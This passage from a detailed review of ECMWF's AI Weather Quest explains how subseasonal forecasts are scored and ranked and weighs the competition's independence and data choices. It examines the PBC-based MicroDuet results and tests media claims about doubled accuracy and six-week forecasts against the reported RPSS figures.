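The second method also averages weekly scores, but it weights each week by climatology's error. Week B accounts for 1.2 of the total error of 2.0, so it counts for 60% instead of half. Climatology's error in a cell is 1.2 when the weather falls in one of the outer fifths and 0.4 when it falls in the middle fifth. Weeks with widespread unusual weather therefore count for more, which seems right for a competition meant to help people prepare for such weather.

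ECMWF describes the season score in two ways on its *Evaluation System* page. It first gives a formula based on totals and explains why averaging weekly scores would be less meaningful, but further down it says season scores are "calculated from mean skill scores across all evaluated weeks".

The code confirms that the score is based on totals. ECMWF's *Forecast Evaluation*, the documentation for the scoring software, shows that the program averages the forecast's errors across all weeks and cells, does the same for climatology's errors, and then divides one average by the other. Both averages cover the same number of values, so the result is the same as dividing the sums. ECMWF says that it uses the same functions for the official scores. The launch slides also ruled out a simple average of weekly scores, and Guan and colleagues use the formula based on totals for their own tests.

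The choice probably matters little for global scores. For example, the two methods would differ by less than 0.001 if climatology's weekly error averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a model's weekly RPSS had a standard deviation of 0.04, and the correlation between them was 0.5. The difference can be much larger for a small region, where most cells may fall in the same quintile at once. If they all fall in the middle fifth, climatology's error is only 0.4, so a forecast with an error of 0.8 gets an RPSS of −1, and a few such weeks could dominate a simple average.

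### Who received a rank

A team's rank depends on its best model. In an example from ECMWF's guide to the leaderboards, the top two models both belong to CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University. The third model, StillLearning, belongs to MicroEnsemble, which therefore ranks second among teams.

This gives teams with three models a small advantage. If three models are equally good and their season scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them will score about 0.008 above their true level on average. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a team's models often share data and methods, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. MicroEnsemble entered three models: MicroDuet, StillLearning and Huracan.

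A "model" here is whatever a team submits under one name, and it can use a different method for each variable. MicroDuet, for example, averages PBC-ECMWF and PBC-PoET for temperature, but uses only PBC-ECMWF for precipitation and only PBC-PoET for pressure. Guan and colleagues chose these combinations before the competition began, based on their scores on 2024 forecasts.

A model received a season score only if its team submitted forecasts in all 13 weeks. This rule kept teams from skipping weeks that looked hard to predict. ECMWF also asks teams to make only minimal changes to a model during a season, although they can rebuild it between seasons. PBC's daily retraining updates its weights but not its method, so PBC presumably counts as the same model throughout a season.

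The rule excluded most entries from full season scoring, which also required forecasts of all three variables. Only 13 of 60 models qualified in autumn and 18 of 66 in winter, according to *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026). A model could still appear in the table for a single variable and period if it had submitted that forecast every week. The season tables therefore rank only models that submitted every week, and some teams that took part are missing from them.

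The tables also include dynamical models from six centres (ECMWF and the national services of the United States, Canada, Russia, Japan and South Korea) and a combination of all six. None of these has a registered team, so ECMWF lists their ranks as "N/A". AIFS, the team that enters ECMWF's own AI models, is ranked like any other competitor.

These benchmarks may be slightly weaker than they could be. ECMWF makes no allowance for small ensembles. Talib and colleagues noted that when ECMWF evaluated the six models before the competition, most of their quintile limits came from hindcasts for roughly 2006–2016. That period is centred about three and a half years earlier than the observed record for autumn 2025. With land warming at about 0.03 °C a year, a normal week would count as about 0.1 °C warmer than normal in a model with these limits. This error alone would lower RPSS by about 0.006 where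 weekly temperatures vary by 1 °C, and by almost nothing where they vary by 3 °C. ECMWF's own model avoids the problem because its hindcasts cover the past 20 years.

### How independent the scoring was

ECMWF calculates the official scores, but it has little room to favour any entrant after forecasts are submitted, because the submitted probabilities, ERA5T and the quintile limits determine each score. The scoring code is public, and registered participants can download the accompanying data. Maps of the forecasts go online two weeks before the first day they cover, which would make it hard to change an entry later unnoticed. ECMWF also releases every submitted forecast under an open licence, so others can recalculate the scores for a whole season.

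Participants have already used this openness to find mistakes. During the training phase, Lu tested one forecast that gave the warmest fifth a probability of 100% everywhere and another that did the same for the coldest fifth. The software gave both the same score. Talib traced the fault to a line that squared the errors incorrectly, and after the fix the forecasts scored −1.19 and −1.62. (The warm one did better because that week in March 2025 was warmer overall than the 20-year record.)

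In *Clarification on using daily climatological quintile boundaries for weekly forecasts*, Tan pointed out that the public code for the quintile limits averaged the seven days up to each date instead of the seven days after it. Talib replied that he had calculated the official limits separately, with the correct dates, and updated the public code. The error therefore probably did not affect the scores, but the published code had not produced every number used in the scoring.

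The benchmarks are harder to reproduce because this also requires debiasing the dynamical model. In *Question about Dynamical_S2SDatabase RPSS Evaluation*, Liu got an RPSS of 0.125 for ECMWF's model, compared with 0.131 on the leaderboard, and wondered whether the choice of time steps explained the gap. The gap is small, but so are some gaps between good models.

#### ERA5T as the truth

The choice of ERA5T is a more serious concern than the arithmetic. ERA5T combines observations with short forecasts from ECMWF's model, and it depends more on the model where observations are sparse. Its rainfall comes largely from those short forecasts. If the model tends to put rain on the wrong side of a mountain range, ERA5T may do so too, and a forecast with the same fault would get credit for it. Talib and colleagues acknowledged four days after the first season began that this could favour systems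 similar to ECMWF's own.

Scoring against ERA5T could help ECMWF's dynamical model, and MicroDuet, against the models of the other five centres. Debiasing removes much of this advantage because it cancels any constant difference between a model and ERA5T, but it leaves differences that vary with the weather. ERA5T should give MicroDuet little or no advantage over AI models trained on ERA5, including those of the AIFS team, because they have learned to reproduce the same dataset.

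Because MicroDuet and ECMWF's dynamical model share underlying forecasts, that resemblance cannot explain a difference between them. But PBC learns from past ERA5 outcomes, while ordinary debiasing takes its quintile limits from the model's own hindcasts. PBC can therefore learn how often ERA5 rainfall falls in each quintile at a given place, including any errors in ERA5. Learning those errors would raise PBC's score without helping a farmer whose rain gauge readings differ from ERA5.

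Scoring the forecasts against other data would show how large this effect is. ECMWF also compares entries with two other rainfall datasets, IMERG and MSWEP, but these comparisons don't affect the rankings. IMERG is NASA's satellite-based estimate, while MSWEP merges rain gauges, satellites and reanalyses such as ERA5. IMERG is the better check because MSWEP is only partly independent of ERA5.

#### People with more than one role

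Two of the PBC preprint's co-authors, Talib and Jakob Schloer, work at ECMWF. Talib leads the scientific side of the competition and maintains its scoring code. An ECMWF (2026) news release names Schloer as the leader of the AIFS team, a rival of MicroEnsemble. The preprint credits both with writing code and reviewing the text. Both co-wrote ECMWF's March 2026 analysis of the first two seasons, which was Talib and colleagues' second article on the competition.

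The preprint gives both men's affiliation, but its competing interests statement mentions only that five authors are Microsoft employees and that no author has a competing interest. The paper uses the competition's results as evidence, so a sentence about Talib's role in the competition would have helped readers.

PBC's authors have also sat on the advisory board. Jonathan Weyn of Microsoft was a member during the first year and sent comments for its January 2026 meeting, while MicroEnsemble was competing in the winter season, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026). Soukayna Mouatadid, one of the preprint's two lead authors, attended the renewed board's first meeting in August 2026, when the first year was almost over. Bo Lu of the China Meteorological Administration, who belongs to the rival team CMAandFDU, also attended. The first-year board also included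 Sebastian Lerch, the lead author of *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

The board gives advice and does not score forecasts. ECMWF invites the board's members and, in its *Terms of Reference Advisory Board for AI Weather Quest* (2026), asks them to help keep the competition fair and credible. Subseasonal forecasting is a small field, so a board without any competitors or their colleagues would lack much of the relevant expertise.

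These connections could influence judgements such as which data count as the truth or which results ECMWF highlights, but they are unlikely to have affected the scores. ECMWF had chosen ERA5T, the variables and the RPSS by March 2025, and anyone who suspects an error in a season score can check it against the released forecasts. The interests involved also differed, since Schloer had his own team and would most obviously have favoured that one if he had wanted to favour any.

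### Changes for the second year

For the second year, ECMWF kept the three original variables and both lead times, and added two kinds of forecast. Teams could practise with the new kinds during what ECMWF's *Competition Structure* calls a bridge period, from 13 August to 11 November 2026, but the practice forecasts did not count. Official entries began on 12 November, and their first scores are due on 18 December. With five kinds of forecast, two lead times and three models, a team can now submit up to 30 forecasts a week.

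One addition is the MJO, whose eastward movement through the tropics forecasters divide into eight phases. Teams give a probability for each phase and for an inactive state. ECMWF scores these forecasts only for the Thursday of each target week, using the Brier skill score because the phases form a loop and have no lowest or highest.

The other addition is the number of tropical storm days in an ocean basin. If one storm is active on three days of a week and two storms are active on two other days, the total is seven. Teams forecast whether this number will be in the lowest, middle or highest third of past values. The competition includes the North Atlantic and north-west Pacific from June to November, and two parts of the southern Indian Ocean from December to February. It checks storm forecasts against an international archive of storm tracks instead of ERA5T.

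The season scores for storms are simple averages of weekly scores, according to the software documentation. The choice between a simple average and a method based on totals matters more here because a basin has only one outcome per week. If the three categories are equally likely, climatology's error is 0.22 when the middle one occurs and 0.56 when either of the others does. Compared with the method based on totals, a simple average therefore gives the forecast's errors in middle-category weeks 2.5 times as much weight relative to those in other weeks. For the MJO, the documentation also describes a simple average, but ECMWF's evaluation page describes a score based on totals.

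Other changes make the results easier to examine. Forecast files now become public as soon as the submission window closes, instead of at the end of the season. ECMWF (2026) announced in its newsletter that it is also adding regional scores to the leaderboards, along with labels that separate purely data-driven models from those that use dynamical forecasts. The overall score still averages only temperature, pressure and precipitation, so the new forecasts do not affect it.

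## What the competition results show

MicroDuet led the first two seasons of the AI Weather Quest. Over those 26 weeks, it beat ECMWF's dynamical model by a statistically significant margin for every variable in both week 3 and week 4. ECMWF did not name the team among its top scorers for spring 2026, when a data problem damaged the team's forecasts.

### How MicroDuet combines its two sources

The mix of PBC-ECMWF and PBC-PoET in MicroDuet depends on the variable. Guan and colleagues used 2024 scores to choose the mix separately for weeks 3 and 4, and got the same mix for both weeks.

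| Variable | What MicroDuet submits | RPSS of PoET without PBC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Equal average of PBC-ECMWF and PBC-PoET | 0.16–0.19 |
| Precipitation | PBC-ECMWF only | 0.03–0.04 |
| Pressure | PBC-PoET only | 0.08–0.10 |

PBC's contribution to MicroDuet's results differs by variable. For precipitation, MicroDuet is PBC applied to ECMWF's ensemble. For pressure, most of the score comes from PoET. PBC raised PoET's 2024 pressure scores by 15–23%, so PoET alone achieved more than four-fifths of the corrected score.

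The team's other two models are StillLearning, which is PBC-ECMWF, and Huracan, which is PoET without PBC. ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble*, the team's page on the competition website, describes MicroDuet as an ensemble of these two and does not mention applying PBC to PoET's output. The preprint is more detailed and probably right, but if the web page were exact, PBC would have contributed nothing to the pressure result. Comparing the scores of all three models would help to separate the contributions, and ECMWF has released the forecasts needed for this comparison.

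The hardware also differed. StillLearning needed at most 48 processors and fewer than four GPUs, the chips that usually train neural networks, while Huracan needed 64 to 256 GPUs.

### Why live forecasts are stronger evidence

In the competition, unlike in the tests on past forecasts, PBC's design could not benefit from hindsight. ECMWF scored the forecasts, and the team had to use data as they arrived. According to ECMWF's team page, scheduled downloads of forecast data failed intermittently. The team also could not reproduce the official evaluation data, and its own version always differed "by a significant margin". PBC therefore probably trained on outcomes slightly different from those used to score it.

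Precipitation is the most direct check on the earlier tests, because MicroDuet forecasts it with PBC-ECMWF alone. MicroDuet's precipitation forecasts scored 0.06–0.07 in autumn 2025, compared with about 0.07 for PBC-ECMWF over 2016–2024. One season is not enough to confirm a nine-year average, but the live score would probably have been lower if hindsight had inflated the earlier score by much.

### September to November 2025

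MicroDuet came first in all six combinations of variable and week. Guan and colleagues report that it beat the debiased dynamical models of six forecasting centres, the combination of all six, three of ECMWF's AI models and the entries of 34 other teams. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar*, the slides from its event for the September–November season, lists 35 teams including MicroEnsemble, which matches this count.

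MicroDuet's lead was most striking for precipitation, for which all six centres' models scored below climatology. The six-centre combination scored above climatology, but MicroDuet had twice its skill in week 3 and three times its skill in week 4. These ratios imply that the combination scored roughly 0.03 in week 3 and 0.02 in week 4, and that MicroDuet led it by 0.03 to 0.04.

Six forecasts with negative skill can average to one with positive skill, for the same reason that averaging helps in PBC. If each of the six scores −0.02, and their probabilities for a typical quintile limit have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average scores about 0.03. The combination is much harder to beat than any single centre's model, so MicroDuet's lead over it is more impressive than its lead over the individual models.

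CMAandFDU finished second overall. Guan and colleagues identify the strongest competitors as CMAandFDU's model, FengshunHybrid, and LPM, a model from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China. They do not give a margin over either model in their text.

### How many rivals had a full season score

Most of the 34 other teams did not compete for the overall season title. Between 25 and 31 teams submitted forecasts each week of the autumn, but few had the complete record required for an overall season score.

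Loegel and colleagues list 13 "models" that met this condition in autumn and 18 in winter. These are actually numbers of teams. The slides from both awards webinars label them that way, and Talib and colleagues count 39 qualifying models across the two seasons, which would be impossible if only 13 and 18 models had qualified. Since each team could enter three models, 39 models from these teams is plausible. (The chart that accompanies the count of 39 adds up to 38.)

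| Season | Teams that took part | Teams with an overall season score | Teams above climatology in both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 35 | 13 | 5 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 37 | 18 | 7 |

So MicroDuet won its first overall title against 12 other teams with complete records.

The number of successful teams rose from five to seven, and scores further down the table improved. Talib and colleagues took this as a sign that teams were improving their models. But the share of qualifying teams that beat climatology hardly changed, going from 38% to 39%. A later ECMWF analysis, for its August 2026 board meeting, found that much of the growth in skillful models came from new entries, while the number among long-standing entries stayed fairly stable.

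### December 2025 to February 2026

MicroDuet again had the best overall score in both week 3 and week 4. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists the six other teams that beat climatology: LP (the team behind LPM), AIFS, CMAandFDU, UWAtmos, CLiMA and scienceAI.

The winter contest was close. ECMWF (2026) placed MicroEnsemble "just above" LP in its news release on the results. LP came second in week 3 and third in week 4, and AIFS came third in week 3 and fourth in week 4.

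LP's scores roughly indicate the level needed to win. Lu Peng, who runs LP, presented them at ECMWF's winter webinar alongside those of ECMWF's dynamical model. The averages below are calculated from the rounded figures.

| Winter RPSS | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
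| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

MicroDuet finished above LPM, so it must have averaged more than 0.067 in week 3 and more than 0.035 in week 4. It therefore led ECMWF's model by at least about 0.02 in both weeks.

The winter was also difficult to forecast. Over 2016–2024, debiased ECMWF averaged 0.10 for temperature in week 3 and 0.07 in week 4, well above its scores that winter. These two sets of ECMWF scores cover different seasons and may differ slightly in how the forecasts were debiased. Even so, a comparison of MicroDuet's winter and 2024 scores should not assume that the weather was equally predictable.

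MicroDuet probably did not lead every variable in winter. Guan and colleagues claim first place for each variable in autumn, but for winter they claim only first place at both ranges. They add that MicroDuet was the only model to beat the six-centre combination for all three variables. *AI Weather Quest*, the MicroEnsemble team's page about the competition, makes the same distinction. The team would very likely have mentioned leading every variable a second time. ECMWF's news release calls MicroEnsemble the "most consistent performer for each weather variable", which also fits a model that did well on every variable without always ranking first.

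### ECMWF's significance test

Talib and colleagues tested whether MicroDuet's lead over ECMWF's dynamical model could be due to chance. They ran a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the weekly scores from both seasons, separately for each variable and range. The lead was significant at the 5% level in all six tests.

The test ranks the 26 weekly differences between the two models' scores by size, from 1 for the smallest to 26 for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the weeks that MicroDuet lost. If the two models were equally good, this sum would average 175.5. For MicroDuet to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, the sum must be 98 or less. It could lose 13 weeks and still pass if those were the 13 smallest differences, whose ranks add up to 91, but only four if they were the largest.

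Pairing the scores by week is important because some weeks are easier to forecast than others for every model. In a comparison of the two season averages, that variation would count as noise. The paired test removes most of it, especially here, where both models start from the same ensemble.

The test also assumes that the weeks are independent. The target weeks do not overlap here, but slow influences such as the MJO can still link them. If each week's difference had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous week's, 26 weeks would contain about as much information as 14 independent ones. A p-value of 0.05 would then really be about 0.15. (The 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower.)

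Even so, MicroDuet is unlikely to have passed all six tests by luck. If the weeks were independent, a model exactly as good as ECMWF's would pass any one test in its own favour 2.5% of the time, and all six less often. The result also agrees with nine years of tests on past forecasts.

Guan and colleagues write that ECMWF recognised MicroDuet as the only submission to beat debiased ECMWF significantly on all six counts. But the published comparison shows only the best model of each type: MicroDuet, AIFShera for purely data-driven models, and one of CMAandFDU's Fengshun models for hybrids. It does not show test results for LPM or for MicroEnsemble's other two models. LPM could not also have beaten ECMWF on all six counts, because its winter pressure scores were below ECMWF's, but StillLearning might have come close.

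### What one or two seasons can establish

Weekly scores vary a lot. Fahamu, a Kenyan team that ran one of ECMWF's AI models, presented results for ten autumn weeks at ECMWF's webinar. Its week 3 pressure scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.20, averaging about 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.09. A better-calibrated model would vary less, but one good week is still weak evidence of skill.

The uncertainty in one model's average lead over another depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from week to week. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.04, the average lead has a standard error of about 0.011 over 13 weeks and 0.008 over 26. Over 13 weeks, a lead of 0.03 to 0.04, like MicroDuet's over the six-centre combination for autumn precipitation, would be about three standard errors, and a lead of 0.01 over a close rival would be less than one.

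The results are therefore good evidence that MicroDuet is better than ECMWF's debiased model, but much weaker evidence that it is better than LPM or the best Fengshun model. MicroDuet would finish ahead of an equally good rival in both seasons one time in four. The week 3 and week 4 forecasts also cover nearly the same weather, so first place in all six autumn categories is weaker evidence than six independent wins would be.

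Teams could also change their models between seasons. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #7 Summary of results* (2026) notes that such changes are hard to link to changes in performance. MicroEnsemble described its models' design in the same words in three successive questionnaires, so it probably made no major changes.

The 26 weeks also ran only from September to early March. In tests on past forecasts, PBC helped ECMWF's model in every season, but these live results cannot confirm that for spring and summer.

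### Post-processing, hybrid and purely data-driven entries

MicroDuet is a post-processing model because it corrects forecasts from a dynamical model. Purely data-driven models use no live dynamical forecasts. Hybrids combine dynamical forecasts with past observations in a single machine-learning system. Talib and colleagues' chart includes 19 data-driven models, 8 post-processing models, 7 hybrids and 4 models whose teams did not describe them.

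Data-driven models were the largest group, but none ranked first overall in either season. AIFShera and the best hybrid each beat ECMWF's dynamical model significantly only for precipitation. ECMWF's precipitation forecasts were fairly easy to beat that winter, since they were barely better than climatology in week 3 and slightly worse in week 4. For temperature and pressure, only post-processing clearly improved on the dynamical model.

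Adding a dynamical forecast did not always improve CMAandFDU's models. Fengshun, the simplest of the three, learned from ERA5 to predict the weekly quintiles directly. It has to start from Monday's weather because ERA5 data arrive late, so its information is three days older than that in the ECMWF run MicroDuet corrects. FengshunAdjust combines three AI models, and FengshunHybrid adds ECMWF's dynamical forecast to FengshunAdjust. According to the team's slides, FengshunHybrid did better in week 3 and FengshunAdjust did better in week 4. FengshunAdjust also had two very poor pressure forecasts, which the team cited as a sign of instability.

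An AI model that is not well calibrated can score badly. Fahamu's weekly precipitation scores in autumn were between −1.0 and −1.5, about as low as those of a forecast that gives one quintile a probability of 100% everywhere. To score that low, Fahamu's forecasts must have given high probabilities to the wrong quintiles in many places. The same model had some skill for pressure.

#### LP's simple rain correction

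LP's precipitation forecast is the most interesting comparison for PBC because it is so simple. It blends the raw and debiased probabilities from the same ECMWF ensemble and requires no training. Lu Peng told ECMWF that the method took fewer than 100 additional lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

Blending the debiased forecast with the raw one raised the winter score from 0.013 to 0.065 in week 3, and from −0.005 to 0.046 in week 4. The blend scored higher than either forecast alone. Part of the gain may come from dry places, where using limits from ERA5 can earn a forecast points without any skill. Averaging probably accounts for much of the rest, since it moderates probabilities that are too extreme in either forecast. If the raw forecast scored 0.02 and the debiased one 0.013, their probabilities would typically have to differ by about 20 percentage points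 at each limit for an equal blend to reach 0.065. Differences that large are plausible for a model with big errors in how often it rains.

This makes PBC's advantage for precipitation look less remarkable. PBC tripled the raw forecast's score in the nine-year test, but a simple blend also achieves a large improvement. MicroDuet did beat LPM on precipitation in autumn, so PBC's extra learning seems to have some value. A test of both methods on the same nine years would show how much. Guan and colleagues compared PBC with raw and debiased ECMWF, but not with the average of the two.

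For temperature and pressure, LP also subtracts the model's average error over recent weeks. This worked for temperature, where LP used the last four weeks. For pressure it used the last three, and its forecasts did worse than ECMWF's. A likely reason is that pressure varies so much from week to week that three weeks of errors mostly reflect chance. Debias++ largely avoids this problem by averaging over 20 years.

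Despite post-processing's success in the competition, ECMWF said at its January 2026 board meeting that it was unlikely to put competitors' methods into operation, because its current work focuses on extending its own AI model and does not include post-processing.

### Results after February 2026

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026. MicroEnsemble also entered that season, but wrote in its questionnaire that "an issue with input data sources" had caused it to submit sub-optimal forecasts. It gave no further details, so it is unclear how many weeks were affected or how the team would have done without the problem.

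Other teams very probably outscored MicroEnsemble in spring, but ECMWF's list of top scorers doesn't prove this or show where MicroEnsemble finished. ECMWF also called AIFS a top scorer for winter, although it came fourth in week 4, and ECMWF's board had suggested featuring a wider range of teams at these events.

The episode matters for practical use because a forecasting centre that ran PBC every week would depend on the same kind of data supply. The team had listed better protection against corrupted and missing data as a goal in its earlier questionnaires.

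SBUHybrid shows that a small team could also do well. ECMWF's *SBUHybrid* describes the work of two researchers at Stony Brook University in New York, who used fewer than four GPUs. They trained a model on climate simulations, which provide many more examples than the observed record. To predict rainfall, for instance, the model uses recent observations and ECMWF's forecasts of other variables, but not ECMWF's rainfall forecast. The team then uses ECMWF's ensemble to help estimate the uncertainty. PBC, by contrast, starts with a dynamical model's forecast of the variable being predicted.

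On 24 September 2026, ECMWF held its webinar on the competition's whole first year. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists MicroEnsemble as a presenter alongside CMAandFDU and CLINT, a European team. Being invited to present does not show how a team ranked, and the announcement does not name the summer season's winner or the team with the best results over the year.

By October another company, the energy firm Envision, was claiming first place. The Chinese financial news site 中金在线 reported in *“远景天机”登顶欧洲权威气象大赛榜首，超长天气预测获国际认可* (2026) that Envision's model, Tianji, had the best combined score for temperature, precipitation and pressure among nearly 20 teams in the latest season. Envision Energy also announced the result in *Envision's Tianji Weather Foundation Model Tops ECMWF's AI Weather Quest* (2026). The latest completed season was June to August, but ECMWF had also begun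 publishing autumn scores by then, so the claim could refer to either season. An autumn result would be provisional, because on the competition's usual schedule the last scores for that season are due on 11 December 2026.

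## How the headline claims compare with the measurements

MIT's announcement of 14 October 2026 and the news coverage that followed described PBC as doubling accuracy, producing the first forecasts to beat climatology, and working up to six weeks ahead. Each claim is based on a real result, but most of the results are narrower than the claims.

### Doubled accuracy

Guan and colleagues write in their abstract that PBC doubles the skill of ECMWF's AI model. Winn wrote in MIT's announcement that PBC doubled accuracy when applied to a "gold-standard forecasting model". The MicroEnsemble team writes on its competition page that MicroDuet doubles the skill of debiased ECMWF.

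The claim about the AI model is correct. PBC raised the average RPSS of AIFS-SUBS in 2025 from 0.03 to about 0.06.

MIT's version is harder to support because Guan and colleagues use "gold standard" for ECMWF's dynamical model. PBC improved that model's debiased forecasts by 26–37% for temperature and 16–32% for pressure. A percentage gain for precipitation isn't meaningful because the debiased forecasts scored near zero. Averaging the scores across all three variables and both weeks before comparing them avoids this problem, and that average rises by roughly two-thirds, from a little under 0.06 to about 0.095. Winn may have been thinking of AIFS-SUBS or MicroDuet.

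MicroEnsemble's claim is plausible for some periods, though the team's page doesn't give the scores behind it. In winter 2025–26, ECMWF's model averaged 0.044 in week 3 and 0.017 in week 4, while LPM averaged 0.067 and 0.035. MicroDuet finished above LPM, so its week 4 score was at least about double ECMWF's. Doubling ECMWF's week 3 score would have required a score of about 0.087, and MicroDuet probably fell short of that, because ECMWF placed MicroEnsemble only "just above" LPM's team that season.

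"Accuracy" is also a misleading word for RPSS. A forecast with a score of $S$ has an error of $1-S$ times climatology's, so raising the score from $S_1$ to $S_2$ reduces the error by

$$\frac{S_2-S_1}{1-S_1}.$$

For AIFS-SUBS, this is 0.03/0.97, or about 3%. The table applies the same formula to other results, using approximate scores.

| Forecast that PBC corrected | RPSS before | RPSS after | Change in skill | Reduction in error |
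|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-SUBS, average | 0.03 | 0.06 | +100% | 3% |
| Debiased ECMWF, week 4 temperature | 0.07 | 0.096 | +37% | 3% |
| Debiased ECMWF, week 4 pressure | 0.06 | 0.079 | +32% | 2% |
| Debiased ECMWF, precipitation | About 0 | 0.07 | No meaningful percentage | 7% |
| PoET, temperature | 0.19 | 0.20 | +5% | 1% |

The 100% and 37% gains remove about the same share of the error. The precipitation gain is the largest in the table and the only one that can't be stated as a percentage in a headline.

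The 3% reduction in error understates the improvement, because no forecaster could remove most of the remaining error. If the best possible forecast at this range scored 0.20, going from 0.03 to 0.06 would remove 18% of the avoidable error. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the 18% is only an illustration.

A reader might reasonably take "accuracy" to mean how often the favoured outcome occurs. For AIFS-SUBS, that frequency would rise only from about 26% to 29%. RPSS grows with the square of the shift from climatology, so doubling the score requires a shift only 41% larger.

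### Nine targets in ten, and first place

The abstract also reports that PBC improves on debiased ECMWF for 91% of pressure, 92% of temperature and 98% of precipitation "targets". Each target is a grid cell scored over nine years, but a reader could take the word to mean a single forecast and conclude that PBC is better nine times out of ten.

The share of individual forecasts that improve is probably much lower. Suppose the forecast probabilities rise or fall in equal steps from the coldest fifth to the warmest, and PBC raises the temperature score from 0.10 to 0.126 by making those steps larger. Suppose also that the new probabilities are exactly right. In a warm-leaning week, the corrected forecast then beats the original only if one of the two warmest fifths occurs, which happens about 59% of the time. Over nine years, that small weekly advantage can still produce an improvement in nearly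 every cell.

The claim of first place "for all weather variables and lead times" applies only to the competition's autumn season. According to MIT's subtitle, the method also "broke records". If this refers to the competition, there was no earlier record to break, because autumn 2025 was its first season.

### Beating climatology for the first time

Winn says PBC makes possible forecasts that "for the first time beat climatologic averages between two and six weeks", but Guan and colleagues' own baselines contradict this. Debiased ECMWF already beat climatology for temperature and pressure over 2016–2024, and PoET without PBC correction beat it for all three variables in 2024.

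Several competitors also did it in real time, including LPM, whose winter scores were positive for every variable in both weeks.

The claim is closest to true for precipitation, where debiased ECMWF had almost no skill. Even for precipitation, raw ECMWF beat climatology over the nine years, and the six-centre combination did so in autumn 2025.

In the nine-year test, PBC made ECMWF's ensemble beat climatology for all three variables in both weeks, while standard debiasing did so only for temperature and pressure. The same was true for some kinds of extreme week. Winn may have been thinking of the raw temperature and pressure forecasts, which did go from worse than climatology to better. Guan and colleagues write more carefully in their introduction that ensembles "routinely underperform" climatology at these ranges, especially outside the tropics.

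Winn also wrote that AI models are even worse than dynamical models at longer ranges. This is out of date for the best AI models, since AIFS-SUBS has about the same skill as ECMWF's dynamical ensemble.

### Two to six weeks

Guan and colleagues tested PBC on days 19 to 32, half of the period from two to six weeks ahead (days 15 to 42). The preprint has no results for week 2, days 15 to 18, or weeks 5 and 6.

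News coverage often cited the longer, six-week range. Gizmodo's headline promised better extreme weather warnings "Up to 6 Weeks Out", according to MIT News' *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*. The full headline of CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* ends with "up to 6 weeks in advance". Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian magazine TechInsider more precisely described forecasts three to four weeks ahead.

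PBC would probably bring some improvement in weeks 5 and 6, because Debias++ needs only a record of past forecasts for those weeks and systematic errors do not disappear at longer ranges. Persistence++ would have less informative observations. Its latest observed week begins 25 days before the target week for a week 3 forecast, and would begin 39 days before a target week that starts on day 33. The input model's signal would also be weaker. Debiased ECMWF's temperature score falls by about 30% from week 3 to week 4, and if it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 0.05 in week 5 and 0.03 in week 6. PBC could therefore improve the forecasts by a large percentage and still leave them with little skill.

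Lester Mackey and Judah Cohen, two of PBC's authors, worked with colleagues on other, early machine-learning models that beat the US government's standard ones at two to four and four to six weeks, according to Microsoft's *Is drought on the horizon?*. That makes it more believable that PBC improves forecasts in weeks 5 and 6, but does not show by how much.

### Shorter ranges

Guan and colleagues report no PBC score for any day before day 19, so the preprint gives no evidence that PBC improves a ten-day forecast. A reader who sees "up to" six weeks in a headline could easily assume that PBC improves ten-day forecasts too.

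PoET's earlier results at shorter ranges are a likely source of confusion. Guan and colleagues cite work in which PoET significantly improved ECMWF's medium-range forecasts, which extend to about two weeks, and outperformed several other correction methods. That work did not involve PBC, and it used an earlier version of PoET than the one in MicroDuet.

PBC could in principle correct shorter-range forecasts too. The percentage gains would probably be smaller, because the weather model has had less time to drift and its forecasts are already much better. For example, adding 0.03 to a score of 0.50 improves it by only 6%.

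### Reliable forecasts and chaos theory

Paul (2026) covered the research for Popular Science in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*. According to the article's subtitle, the model "challenges 50 years of chaos theory".

Whether the forecasts are "reliable" depends on what the word means. Meteorologists call a forecast reliable if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. PBC is designed to achieve this, and it reduced the average error in ECMWF's probabilities, but a lower average error doesn't guarantee reliability. Most people call a forecast reliable if it usually comes true. PBC's forecasts don't meet that standard even in week 3, when a typical warm-leaning forecast gives the warmest fifth only about a one in three chance.

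ECMWF describes its own forecasts at this range more cautiously. Its December news article, *AIFS-SUBS*, includes the AI model's map for Christmas week 2026, from a forecast started on 29 November. The map shows a tendency towards mild weather across most of Europe, about 1 °C above normal. ECMWF warns that week 4 forecasts are "highly uncertain" and that the map shows a shift in the odds rather than a precise forecast, and the same caution applies to PBC.

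PBC does not challenge chaos theory, because the two-week limit applies to the daily sequence of weather, which PBC doesn't predict. Weather models could also predict some slow changes more than two weeks ahead without PBC. For example, 45 members of an AIFS-SUBS ensemble predicted, 17 days in advance, the breakdown of the stratospheric polar vortex on 10 November 2026.

### What outside meteorologists said

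On 13 November, Ken Mahan, a meteorologist at the Boston Globe, called the technique "a tremendous breakthrough in the accuracy of longer range forecasting", according to MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*. He expected it to give people more time to prepare for cold snaps and floods. He also mentioned better "storm forecasts", but Guan and colleagues did not test forecasts of individual storms.

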